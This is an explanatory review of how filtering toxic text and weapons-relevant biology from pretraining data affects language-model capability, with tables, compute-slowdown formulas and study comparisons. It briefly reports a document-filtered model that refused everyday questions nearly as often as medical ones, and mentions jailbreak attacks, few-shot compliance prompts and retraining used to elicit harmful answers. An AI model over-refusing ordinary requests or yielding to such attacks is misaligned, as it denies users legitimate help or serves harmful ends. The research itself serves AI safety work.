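# Does the capability cost of filtering pretraining data grow or shrink with model scale?

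## What does it mean for a data filter to cost capability, and how is the cost measured?

Filtering pretraining data means removing certain kinds of text from the corpus used for a language model's first, large round of training. Developers filter out toxic language, science that could help somebody build a weapon and, more recently, text about AI itself. Filtering appeals to them because its effects are durable. Users can often coax or retrain a finished model into revealing knowledge it withholds, but they have a much harder time with knowledge it never acquired. However, a text rarely teaches only one thing. A virology paper that would help a bioterrorist also teaches cell biology, some statistics and the way scientists write, and removing the paper removes all of that. A filter's target domain is the knowledge or ability the developer wants to remove, and its collateral cost is any loss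 of ability elsewhere.

Little is public about how much capability commercial models lose to filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, noted that several companies had mentioned filtering publicly, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it, or how they judged the result. Almost all published measurements come from models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models. The practical question is therefore whether the capability loss stays as small as it looks in these experiments, grows, or disappears as models and their training runs get larger.

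### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this process over hundreds of billions of tokens, or many more.

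Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes roughly two operations and working out the correction takes four. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which comes to 2.3 × 10^22 operations by this rule. They measured about 3.1 × 10^22, mainly because their software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. According to *Predictable Scale* (2025), a study that drew on about 1,000 trained models, state-of-the-art runs often exceed 10^25 operations, over 300 times the amount O'Brien and colleagues measured.

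Researchers measure how well a model predicts by computing its loss on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability with a geometric mean of about one in seven.

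Loss falls roughly as a power of compute: loss = a · C^(−α), where C is the compute and α is the scaling exponent. With an α of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. To plan a large training run, developers fit this law to a handful of small runs and use it to predict the large run's loss, as *Skaling* (2026) describes.

### How a filter works

The filter that takes the least compute is a blocklist, which only matches strings and needs no expensive hardware. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on their target domain, biology relevant to weapons. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing two or more of them. This method is crude, because a random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which also appear in plenty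 of harmless biology.

A classifier filters more precisely than a blocklist. It is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to score how likely each text is to belong to the target domain. The developer picks a threshold and removes whatever scores above it, so a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier only on documents the blocklist had flagged. They scored long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. In the short final phase of training, a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

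Document filtering like this also discards everything around the offending passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain. Its document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The paper's alternative, token filtering, scores each token in its context. Training can then keep a flagged token as context without teaching the model to predict it, or replace the token with a blank placeholder.

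After filtering, a developer may replace the removed data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report from Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) drew their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the filtered text. In one version, they also added documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared to the final phase of training, to keep the amount of science about the same.

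A filter's recall is the share of target-domain documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target domain. On a test set of labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. In a corpus of 10,000 documents with 100 in the target domain, a filter with those rates would remove 98 of the 100. Those 98 would make up 44% of the documents removed, so the filter would remove about 223 in total, including about 125 harmless ones.

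The blocklist's precision was probably below 44% on the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents came from the target domain, a far higher share than on the web. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while the blocklist and classifier together, at a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94%. If the second figure is close to the true share of target text, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless.

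Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, so stricter filters tend to remove more harmless text too. But a filter that scores well on a labelled test can still work poorly in practice. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers by F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall. The best was a prompted version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.96, ahead of a much smaller purpose-trained model at 0.94. When they used the two in sequence to filter a real corpus, the resulting model did slightly *better* on questions about weapons than one trained without filtering. They suspect that their synthetic test documents looked too little like real pretraining text. Measuring a filter's effect therefore requires training models with and without it.

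### What the developer can lose

Researchers worry most about losing adjacent knowledge, meaning legitimate knowledge close to the target domain. Some of it is lost because imprecise classifiers remove documents outside that domain, but even a perfect classifier would not save all of it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For one model, they removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. That model had a higher loss on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment than an unfiltered model, even though the filter had left those articles in. Evidently, training on biology helps a model predict text about medicine.

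Filtering also leaves fewer tokens. Whether this matters depends on whether compute or data limits training. In compute-limited training, the developer has more usable text than the compute budget can cover, so other documents can replace the removed ones with almost no loss of capability. In data-limited training, fresh text is scarce, so the developer must repeat text, accept worse text, or train on less. A filter that removes 8% of the tokens without replacement leaves the model about where it would be if training had stopped 8% early.

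Filtering may also weaken a model's ability to recognise the removed kind of content and handle it sensibly. This concern comes from work on toxic language, where some researchers found that models with less exposure to toxic text were worse at spotting it. Rathi and Radford looked for the same effect in medicine. They trained simple probes on the models' internal activations and found that filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and that the gap closed as the models grew. Small token-filtered models did substantially worse, however, at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that it is easier for a model to tell familiar material from unfamiliar than to make distinctions within the unfamiliar material. The way a filter removes text can also affect how a model handles the topic. When they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter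 models to refuse medical questions while answering everyday ones, the document-filtered model refused everyday questions nearly as often as medical ones. The model with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of everyday questions.

Finally, classifying the data takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive pipeline used 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the training compute. Half of that went on generating synthetic examples to train the classifier, which only has to be done once. Running the classifier over the corpus took about a quarter of one percent of the training compute. This is the only cost whose trend with scale follows from arithmetic. Classification compute grows with the number of tokens, while training compute grows with tokens times parameters. If a model has ten times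 the parameters, classification therefore takes a tenth of its former share of the training compute, unless the larger model needs a larger classifier. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over their whole corpus and used a much smaller model instead.

### What a matched-token comparison leaves out

Most filtering experiments use a matched-token comparison, or something close to it, in which the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same number of tokens. This isolates the effect of *which* text the model trains on. If the filtered model had trained on 8% less text, a drop in its scores could have come from either the missing biology or the shorter training.

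A matched-token comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing tokens, because the experimenter replaces the ones the filter removes. Chen and colleagues replaced them with fresh examples from a surplus that the unfiltered model never used. A developer with limited data has no such surplus, because it would have trained the unfiltered model on those examples too. O'Brien and colleagues instead repeated a little of the remaining data, which does little harm when the corpus has been used only once. A developer already on its fourth pass through its best text should expect less benefit from a fifth. A matched-token comparison that finds no capability loss therefore applies when replacement text of similar quality is available.

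Matching the number of training steps can turn the cost into a gain. Shilov and colleagues did this, so their filtered models trained on history, geography and culture during the steps that the unfiltered model spent on biology. Both the narrow filter and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment produced a lower loss on those general subjects than no filter. This benefit is real but unsurprising, and it goes to developers who have more general text to train on.

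### Which score to compare

The most familiar measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. For multiple-choice questions, it makes sense to subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, as Chen and colleagues do. With four options, guessing gives 25% on average, so a one-point drop from 35% to 34% is a loss of a tenth of the model's accuracy above chance.

Benchmarks work badly for small models because many of them score at chance whether or not their training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and only the largest gave a usable signal on medical exam questions. Loss is better for tracking a trend across model sizes because it changes smoothly with size and has no chance level that hides differences between small models. But it is only a proxy for capability, and Shilov and colleagues caution that their loss figures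 may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

The measured effect of a filter depends on which text the loss is computed on. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) points out that loss on a general validation set is in effect a weighted mixture of everything the model is supposed to learn, and Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, observe that scaling laws usually rest on such aggregates. An aggregate can hide the damage a filter does. If general biology makes up 2% of the held-out text and the loss on it rises by 5%, overall loss rises by only about 0.1%. Rathi and Radford therefore used separate test sets: medical articles for the target domain, biology preprints for adjacent knowledge, and papers from fields such as physics and philosophy for everything else.

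### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss of 1% means little to most people, including the people who sign off on training budgets. Rathi and Radford translate it into compute, with a method that they trace to Held and colleagues and to Shilov and colleagues. They train a series of unfiltered models at increasing sizes and plot loss against compute. For a filtered model that used compute C, they read off the plot how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. Call that C_b. The compute slowdown is

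S = C / C_b

and an S of 1.2 means that the filtered model used 1.2 times the compute that an unfiltered model needs to do equally well. (The formula in Rathi and Radford's appendix has the ratio the other way up, but they report their results in this sense.) In the target domain a large S is what the developer wants, and that is where Rathi and Radford mainly apply it in their token-filtering experiments. Everywhere else S measures the damage. One filter can have very different values on different text. In the Wikipedia experiment the narrow filter had an S above 1 on medicine and chemistry, where its loss was higher than the unfiltered model's, and below 1 on general subjects, where it was lower.

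To see how S changes with scale, suppose that both kinds of model follow a power law:

unfiltered loss = a_b · C^(−α_b)

filtered loss = a_f · C^(−α_f)

The factors a_b and a_f set the height of each curve, and the exponents α_b and α_f set how steeply it falls. Setting the filtered loss at compute C equal to the unfiltered loss at compute C_b, solving for C_b and dividing C by the result gives

S = (a_f / a_b)^(1/α_b) · C^(1 − α_f/α_b)

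The last exponent determines whether S grows or shrinks with scale. If α_f equals α_b, that exponent is zero and S is the same at every scale. If α_f is smaller than α_b, the filtered model improves more slowly as compute rises, and S grows. If α_f is larger, S shrinks, and with enough compute the filtered model overtakes the unfiltered one.

Small differences in loss produce large values of S. If α = 0.05 for both models and the filtered model's loss is 1% higher, then S = 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20, or about 1.22, so the filtered model needs about 22% more compute to match the unfiltered model's loss. The table starts from this case and shows what happens after a thousandfold increase in compute if the filtered model's exponent is slightly different.

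| Filtered exponent (unfiltered: 0.050) | S at the start | S after 1,000 times more compute | Loss gap by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.0% |
| 0.049 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.7% |
| 0.051 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.3% |

A change of 0.001 in the exponent determines whether the cost nearly doubles or mostly disappears. Such a small difference is hard to detect with a handful of small models, and errors in estimating it are a large part of why extrapolation is hard. Noise in the measured loss is also amplified, so an error of 0.1% shifts S by 2%.

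Even if S stays constant as scale increases, the compute lost to filtering grows in proportion to the training run, because S is a ratio. At S = 1.22, a filtered run of 10^25 operations does no better than an unfiltered run of about 8.2 × 10^24. The difference is enough compute for more than fifty training runs of the size that O'Brien and colleagues carried out.

The formula also leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove, which exists because some of language is unpredictable, such as a stranger's surname. A more realistic law adds a constant floor to the power term, and near the floor the same percentage gap gives a larger S. Suppose the floor is 1.5 nats and the removable part falls with an exponent of 0.2. At a total loss of 2.0, a gap of 1% is 0.02 nats, which is 4% of the removable 0.5 nats, so S is 1.04^5, or about 1.22 again. At a total loss of 1.6, only 0.1 nats are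 removable. A gap of 1% is then 16% of the removable part, and S is about 2.1, whereas a power law without a floor would still give 1.22.

A filter might also raise the floor for some kinds of text, if it removed the only source of something the model needs to predict them. An unfiltered model would then fall below the filtered model's floor at some finite amount of compute, and beyond that point S would grow nearly in proportion to the developer's compute.

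## What do models lose when toxic text is removed?

Abusive language is one of the older targets of pretraining filters. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) describes how Google's T5 team dropped every web page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, and how DeepMind screened the data for its Gopher and Chinchilla models with SafeSearch. The main measurements of how such filters affect capability date from 2021 to 2023 and come from models of about 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their exact numbers are out of date, but they are the source of the concern about whether filtered models can recognise the removed content.

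Most of this work relies on Perspective API, a Jigsaw classifier trained on human-rated online comments. It scores text from 0 to 1, representing the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave a discussion. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not that the abuse is worse.

### The effect on loss

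In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. All three thresholds are very strict. C4 had already been filtered with the obscenity list, and only about 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. Even at a threshold of 0.2, then, about 24 of every 25 removed documents scored below 0.5, meaning they were probably harmless according to Perspective.

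The table gives each model's loss on web text that scored below 0.1, web text that scored 0.5 or more, and Wikipedia articles. The last row is for a smaller model that Welbl and colleagues trained without a filter.

| Model | Least toxic web text | Most toxic web text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
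| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

All three filters made the model much worse at predicting toxic text. Even the mildest left it worse at this than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Filtering at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1 did little harm to other capabilities. On harmless web text, the stricter of these two filters even gave slightly lower loss, so a difference of a hundredth of a nat is evidently not meaningful. Filtering at 0.05 did much more harm, reducing accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

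Interpolating between the smaller and larger unfiltered models gives a rough estimate of the compute slowdown, S. At a threshold of 0.2, S is about 1.2 on harmless web text and 1.3 on Wikipedia. At 0.05, it rises to about 2.3 and 2.8, respectively. These estimates assume that both unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, and two points are too few to fit a reliable scaling law.

Filtering the training data made the models' output less toxic. Welbl and colleagues gave each model toxic prompts, sampled 25 continuations per prompt, and counted how often at least one was toxic. The rate fell from 87% without a filter to 63%, 56% and 41% as the thresholds got stricter. However, they got it down to 31% without any retraining by letting the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and having a separate classifier pick the least toxic. Data filtering therefore already looked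 like an inefficient way to stop a model from writing abuse in 2021.

### Text by and about minority groups

In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, filtering raised the loss more on text associated with some demographic groups than others, which the average loss doesn't show. The model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English already had a much higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

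*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) reported the same harm. According to Longpre and colleagues, it found that steering a model's output with a toxicity classifier gave the worst predictions of all on text from under-represented communities. Switching from data filtering to output control therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Much of the loss comes from classifiers that tend to give high toxicity scores to text that merely mentions a minority or uses its dialect. Among the continuations from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model that Perspective still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were harmless. A less biased classifier would reduce this part of the loss because it would flag less harmless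 text. But even a perfect toxicity classifier would not improve a model's ability to recognise abuse, and might well make it worse.

### Recognising abuse and producing it

Welbl and colleagues found a first sign of this when they trained a simple toxicity classifier on the models' internal representations. Its F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the model filtered at the strictest threshold.

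Longpre and colleagues measured the effect much more thoroughly. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, some on C4 and some on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, research papers, code and web pages. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the obscenity list, and 24% of it scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They tried five toxicity thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, the obscenity list on its own, and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. They report a single number of training steps for models of this size, equivalent to about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models apparently trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered ones, but on fewer different texts.

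To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive and hateful language, then measured how reliably it ranked toxic examples above harmless ones. To test toxic output, they sampled continuations of toxic prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table shows the percentage change in each score compared with the model trained on the whole corpus. "QA" is the average over a large set of question-answering tests, which they reported for C4.

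| Filter | C4 kept | Recognition | Toxic output | QA | Pile kept | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 | – | – | – |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
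| 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Obscenity list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | – | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

Filtering reduces both recognition of toxic text and toxic output on both corpora, but by very different amounts. At a threshold of 0.5 on C4, recognition falls by less than 2% and toxic output by about a third, which seems like an acceptable tradeoff. The large drop in recognition at 0.3 comes mostly from DynaHate, a dataset of adversarial examples. On its fourth round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on the other two datasets it fell by less than two points. Strict filtering therefore reduced recognition most on the hard cases, which are presumably the ones content moderators most need help with.

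The individual scores may be unreliable because Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs. They report two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, one as a baseline for the toxicity filters and one as a baseline for a set of quality filters. On one dataset the two scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a gap as large as most of the effects in the table. Still, recognition falls at every step down in threshold on both corpora, which is unlikely to be chance.

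### Toxicity or missing text?

The toxicity filter is unlikely to hurt recognition just by leaving less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one kind of source left out. Recognition rose by 0.2% without code and mathematics (19% of the corpus) and fell by 0.2% without biomedical papers (15%). It fell by 1.6% when the toxicity filter at 0.5 removed 19% of the corpus, and by 1.3% when only the books were left out, which make up 7% of the corpus and are its most toxic part.

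The loss on question answering is harder to explain. At a threshold of 0.3, performance fell most on questions drawn from web pages (4.4%) and Wikipedia (3.8%), neither of which is obviously related to abuse. The smaller size of the filtered corpus, which Longpre and colleagues suspected was the cause, does not seem to explain the loss by itself. When they removed more than half of C4 with a quality filter, which drops text that looks unlike Wikipedia and books, average question answering improved by 0.7%. Removing low-quality text does little harm, even in large amounts, but toxic text is often not low quality. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents were longer than average and scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. For example, a toxicity filter can remove well-edited novels because they contain swearing and sex.

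Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran a more direct control on a much smaller scale. They used a corpus of about 100 million words that included child-directed speech, subtitles, children's books and Wikipedia. Their classifiers flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. They trained one compact language model on the full corpus, one without the flagged sentences, and one without an equal number of harmless sentences. On tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, both models trained on less text did slightly worse than the model trained on everything, and by about the same amount. In this experiment, the drop in general ability came from having less text. A developer limited by compute would have spare text to replace what was removed.

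Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Removing the toxic sentences reduced this preference significantly, and by more than in the control. This result is compatible with Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering made things worse for minorities, because a model can become less likely to repeat a stereotype about a group while getting worse at predicting what members of that group write.

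More filtering experiments should include this control, but it is unclear how far its result carries over to web-scale training. A model trained on 100 million words has so little data that losing any 3% hurts performance, and tests this simple would probably miss subtler damage.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic output in later training. This advice still makes sense because few people now use a model straight out of pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the approach by adding toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it.

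Researchers trained OLMo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models for each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added the posts on top, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying whether a statement was toxic, which fits the results from 2023.

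Replacing a fifth of the clean text with 4chan posts seems to have done no harm to general ability that tests at this scale could detect. In a separate comparison that kept total tokens equal, so that the posts did displace clean text, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so all these results are close to chance, and the 1.6-point gain is weak evidence that the posts improve general knowledge. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. One of the eight went from 58% to 50% and back to 57% as the toxic share rose from 0% to 10% to 20%, which gives an idea of how noisy individual scores are.

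Li and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens afterwards, so they applied several methods of reducing toxicity to models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. These included a plain instruction to be respectful; steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a "toxic" direction while it writes; fine-tuning on example answers; and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one of the two test sets, from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text, which shows how each treatment affected general ability.

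| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, although the difference was slight after plain fine-tuning. Weak steering gave the most convincing result, cutting toxicity by two thirds while raising loss by only 0.03. Strong steering brought toxicity down to 2.6, but the loss of 3.23 means the model was also much worse at everything else. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose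 again above that share.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks worked about 80% of the time on each model. With strong steering, they worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows that some exposure to toxic text helps the later treatment, but not how much of that help a model already gets from the abuse in an ordinary corpus. They compared a corpus that was almost free of toxic text with one that contained a large amount of the internet's most toxic text. A developer who filters a normal web crawl is choosing between a little toxic text and less of it. The result therefore doesn't settle whether to filter toxic text, although Li and colleagues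 call it a definitive answer.

### Rewriting and labelling

Instead of removing toxic text, a developer can reword it or label it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort web data into safe and unsafe, and rewrote unsafe material as safer narratives. They also added synthetic texts that show refusals and the moral reasons for them, and marked unsafe content with a special token that they could later use to steer the model away from it. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, and the researchers report no loss on general tasks. Those figures are for all four measures together, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

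Trhlik and colleagues tested rewriting separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B rephrase the toxic sentences in their small corpus and dropped only the 0.42% of sentences that it could not clean up. General performance rose slightly, whereas deletion had lowered it, as we would expect if deletion hurts performance by leaving less text to train on. But bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that the larger model passed on its own style and biases in the rewritten sentences.

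Labeling text for toxicity has also had mixed results. One of Li and colleagues' baselines was an earlier technique that starts each training text with a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. Toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on the test set in the table above, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on their other test set.

### Why recognition might suffer

A toxicity filter leaves much abusive vocabulary in the corpus, because slurs and threats still appear in news reports, court records and dictionaries on pages that score below the threshold overall. The filter removes examples of people using those words against one another. A model trained on the remaining text can learn what a slur means and whom it refers to, but it sees few cases in which the same word is harmless in one sentence and an attack in the next. Toxicity tests require a model to distinguish these uses. Medical text, by contrast,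 is identifiable by its vocabulary, which may be why Rathi and Radford's models could still recognise it after filtering.

Some details of Longpre and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The obscenity list removes every page that contains a listed word, even if the use is innocent, so it removes vocabulary as well as hostility. On C4 it lowered recognition by 1.8%, the same as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which removed a similar share of the corpus. If the words themselves mattered much, the list should have lowered recognition more. Recognition also fell least on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle and implicit prejudice, where the score on C4 only dropped from 91.1 to 90.2 at the strictest threshold. Perspective probably misses politely worded prejudice, in which case the filtered models had still read plenty of it. Neither point proves much, because the filters differ in other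 ways too.

A neural network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts must overlap, and Li and colleagues expected rare ones to overlap most. They tested this in a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. The patterns they made rare overlapped more with the others, and the effect faded as they added examples back. They also trained a simple probe on each attention head of the billion-parameter models to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text, and more of that model's probes reached a high accuracy. If toxicity shares its internal direction with unrelated concepts, it's harder to detect, and suppressing it damages those concepts as well. That would explain both the penalty in recognition and the success of steering.

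### Whether model size matters

These experiments cannot show whether any of the costs grow or shrink with scale. Welbl and colleagues trained two sizes of model but applied the filters only to the larger one. The smaller model is a baseline for judging how large the cost is at 1.4 billion parameters, but it doesn't show the cost of filtering at a second size. Li and colleagues used a single size, as did Trhlik and colleagues in their toxicity experiment.

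Comparing the studies with each other doesn't show how the cost changes with scale either. Each used different data, thresholds and tests, and the filtered models whose sizes are given above all had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, except for Trhlik and colleagues' small model. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, Longpre and colleagues' runs took about 1.7 × 10^21 operations each, around 6,000 times fewer than the 10^25 that state-of-the-art runs often exceed.

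Longpre and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, but used it only to study the age of the training data. Each year between the date of the pretraining text and the date of the test lowered the large model's score by 0.41 points on average and the small model's by 0.08. They suggest that a very small model may be unable to pick up such subtle features of its data. If the same holds for toxic text, the loss in ability to recognize toxicity could be undetectable in tiny models and grow with model size, at least over that range. But this is weak evidence for a trend, because it comes from only two models, one of them tiny, and old text is a different problem from missing text.

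## What do models lose when text on dangerous science is removed?

Specialist knowledge should be easier to filter out than toxicity. A model can learn abusive language from almost any large sample of the internet, whereas a specific finding about a virus may appear in only a few papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this difference explains why filtering worked in their biology experiments but had done little to stop models from complying with harmful requests. To support this explanation, they tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' study. Compared with the model trained on unfiltered text, the one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content was only slightly harder to retrain to help with harmful requests, and it was easier to get to comply by including a few examples of compliance in the prompt.

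If they are right, a developer can remove dangerous science by filtering out a small part of the corpus, and most of the unintended capability loss should be in neighbouring fields. The main public evidence comes from their paper, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, and the report by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic.

### Testing for weapons-related knowledge

Both teams measured knowledge of the target domain with WMDP, a public set of four-option questions written by subject experts. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the 1,273 biology questions, which cover subjects such as virology, bioterrorism and viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy.

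A model can do well on these questions without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, leaving 868 "robust" ones. They also ran a "cloze" test, in which the model is never shown the options side by side. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

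A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To rule this out, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained roughly two points on the robust questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

### What the two teams removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on a final 50 billion tokens that were half web pages and half academic papers, Wikipedia, instructions with answers, and technical forum posts. They put more science than usual into this final phase so that the unfiltered model would score well on WMDP, leaving room for filtering to lower the score. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the compute contract for all the runs cost $476,000.

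The "Strong Filter" removed every document that the blocklist flagged. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, or roughly 35 million out of about 410 million, and 9.36% in the final phase. The "Weak Filter" did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small open model for analysing text. Building and running the Weak Filter took 0.61% as much compute as training the model, compared with 0.83% for using the classifier in both phases.

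The removed text included a lot of ordinary medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues read a random sample of the text the Weak Filter removed from the final phase and found a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and an article about rejection of lung transplants. The sample also included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They concluded that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they did not measure the rates on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

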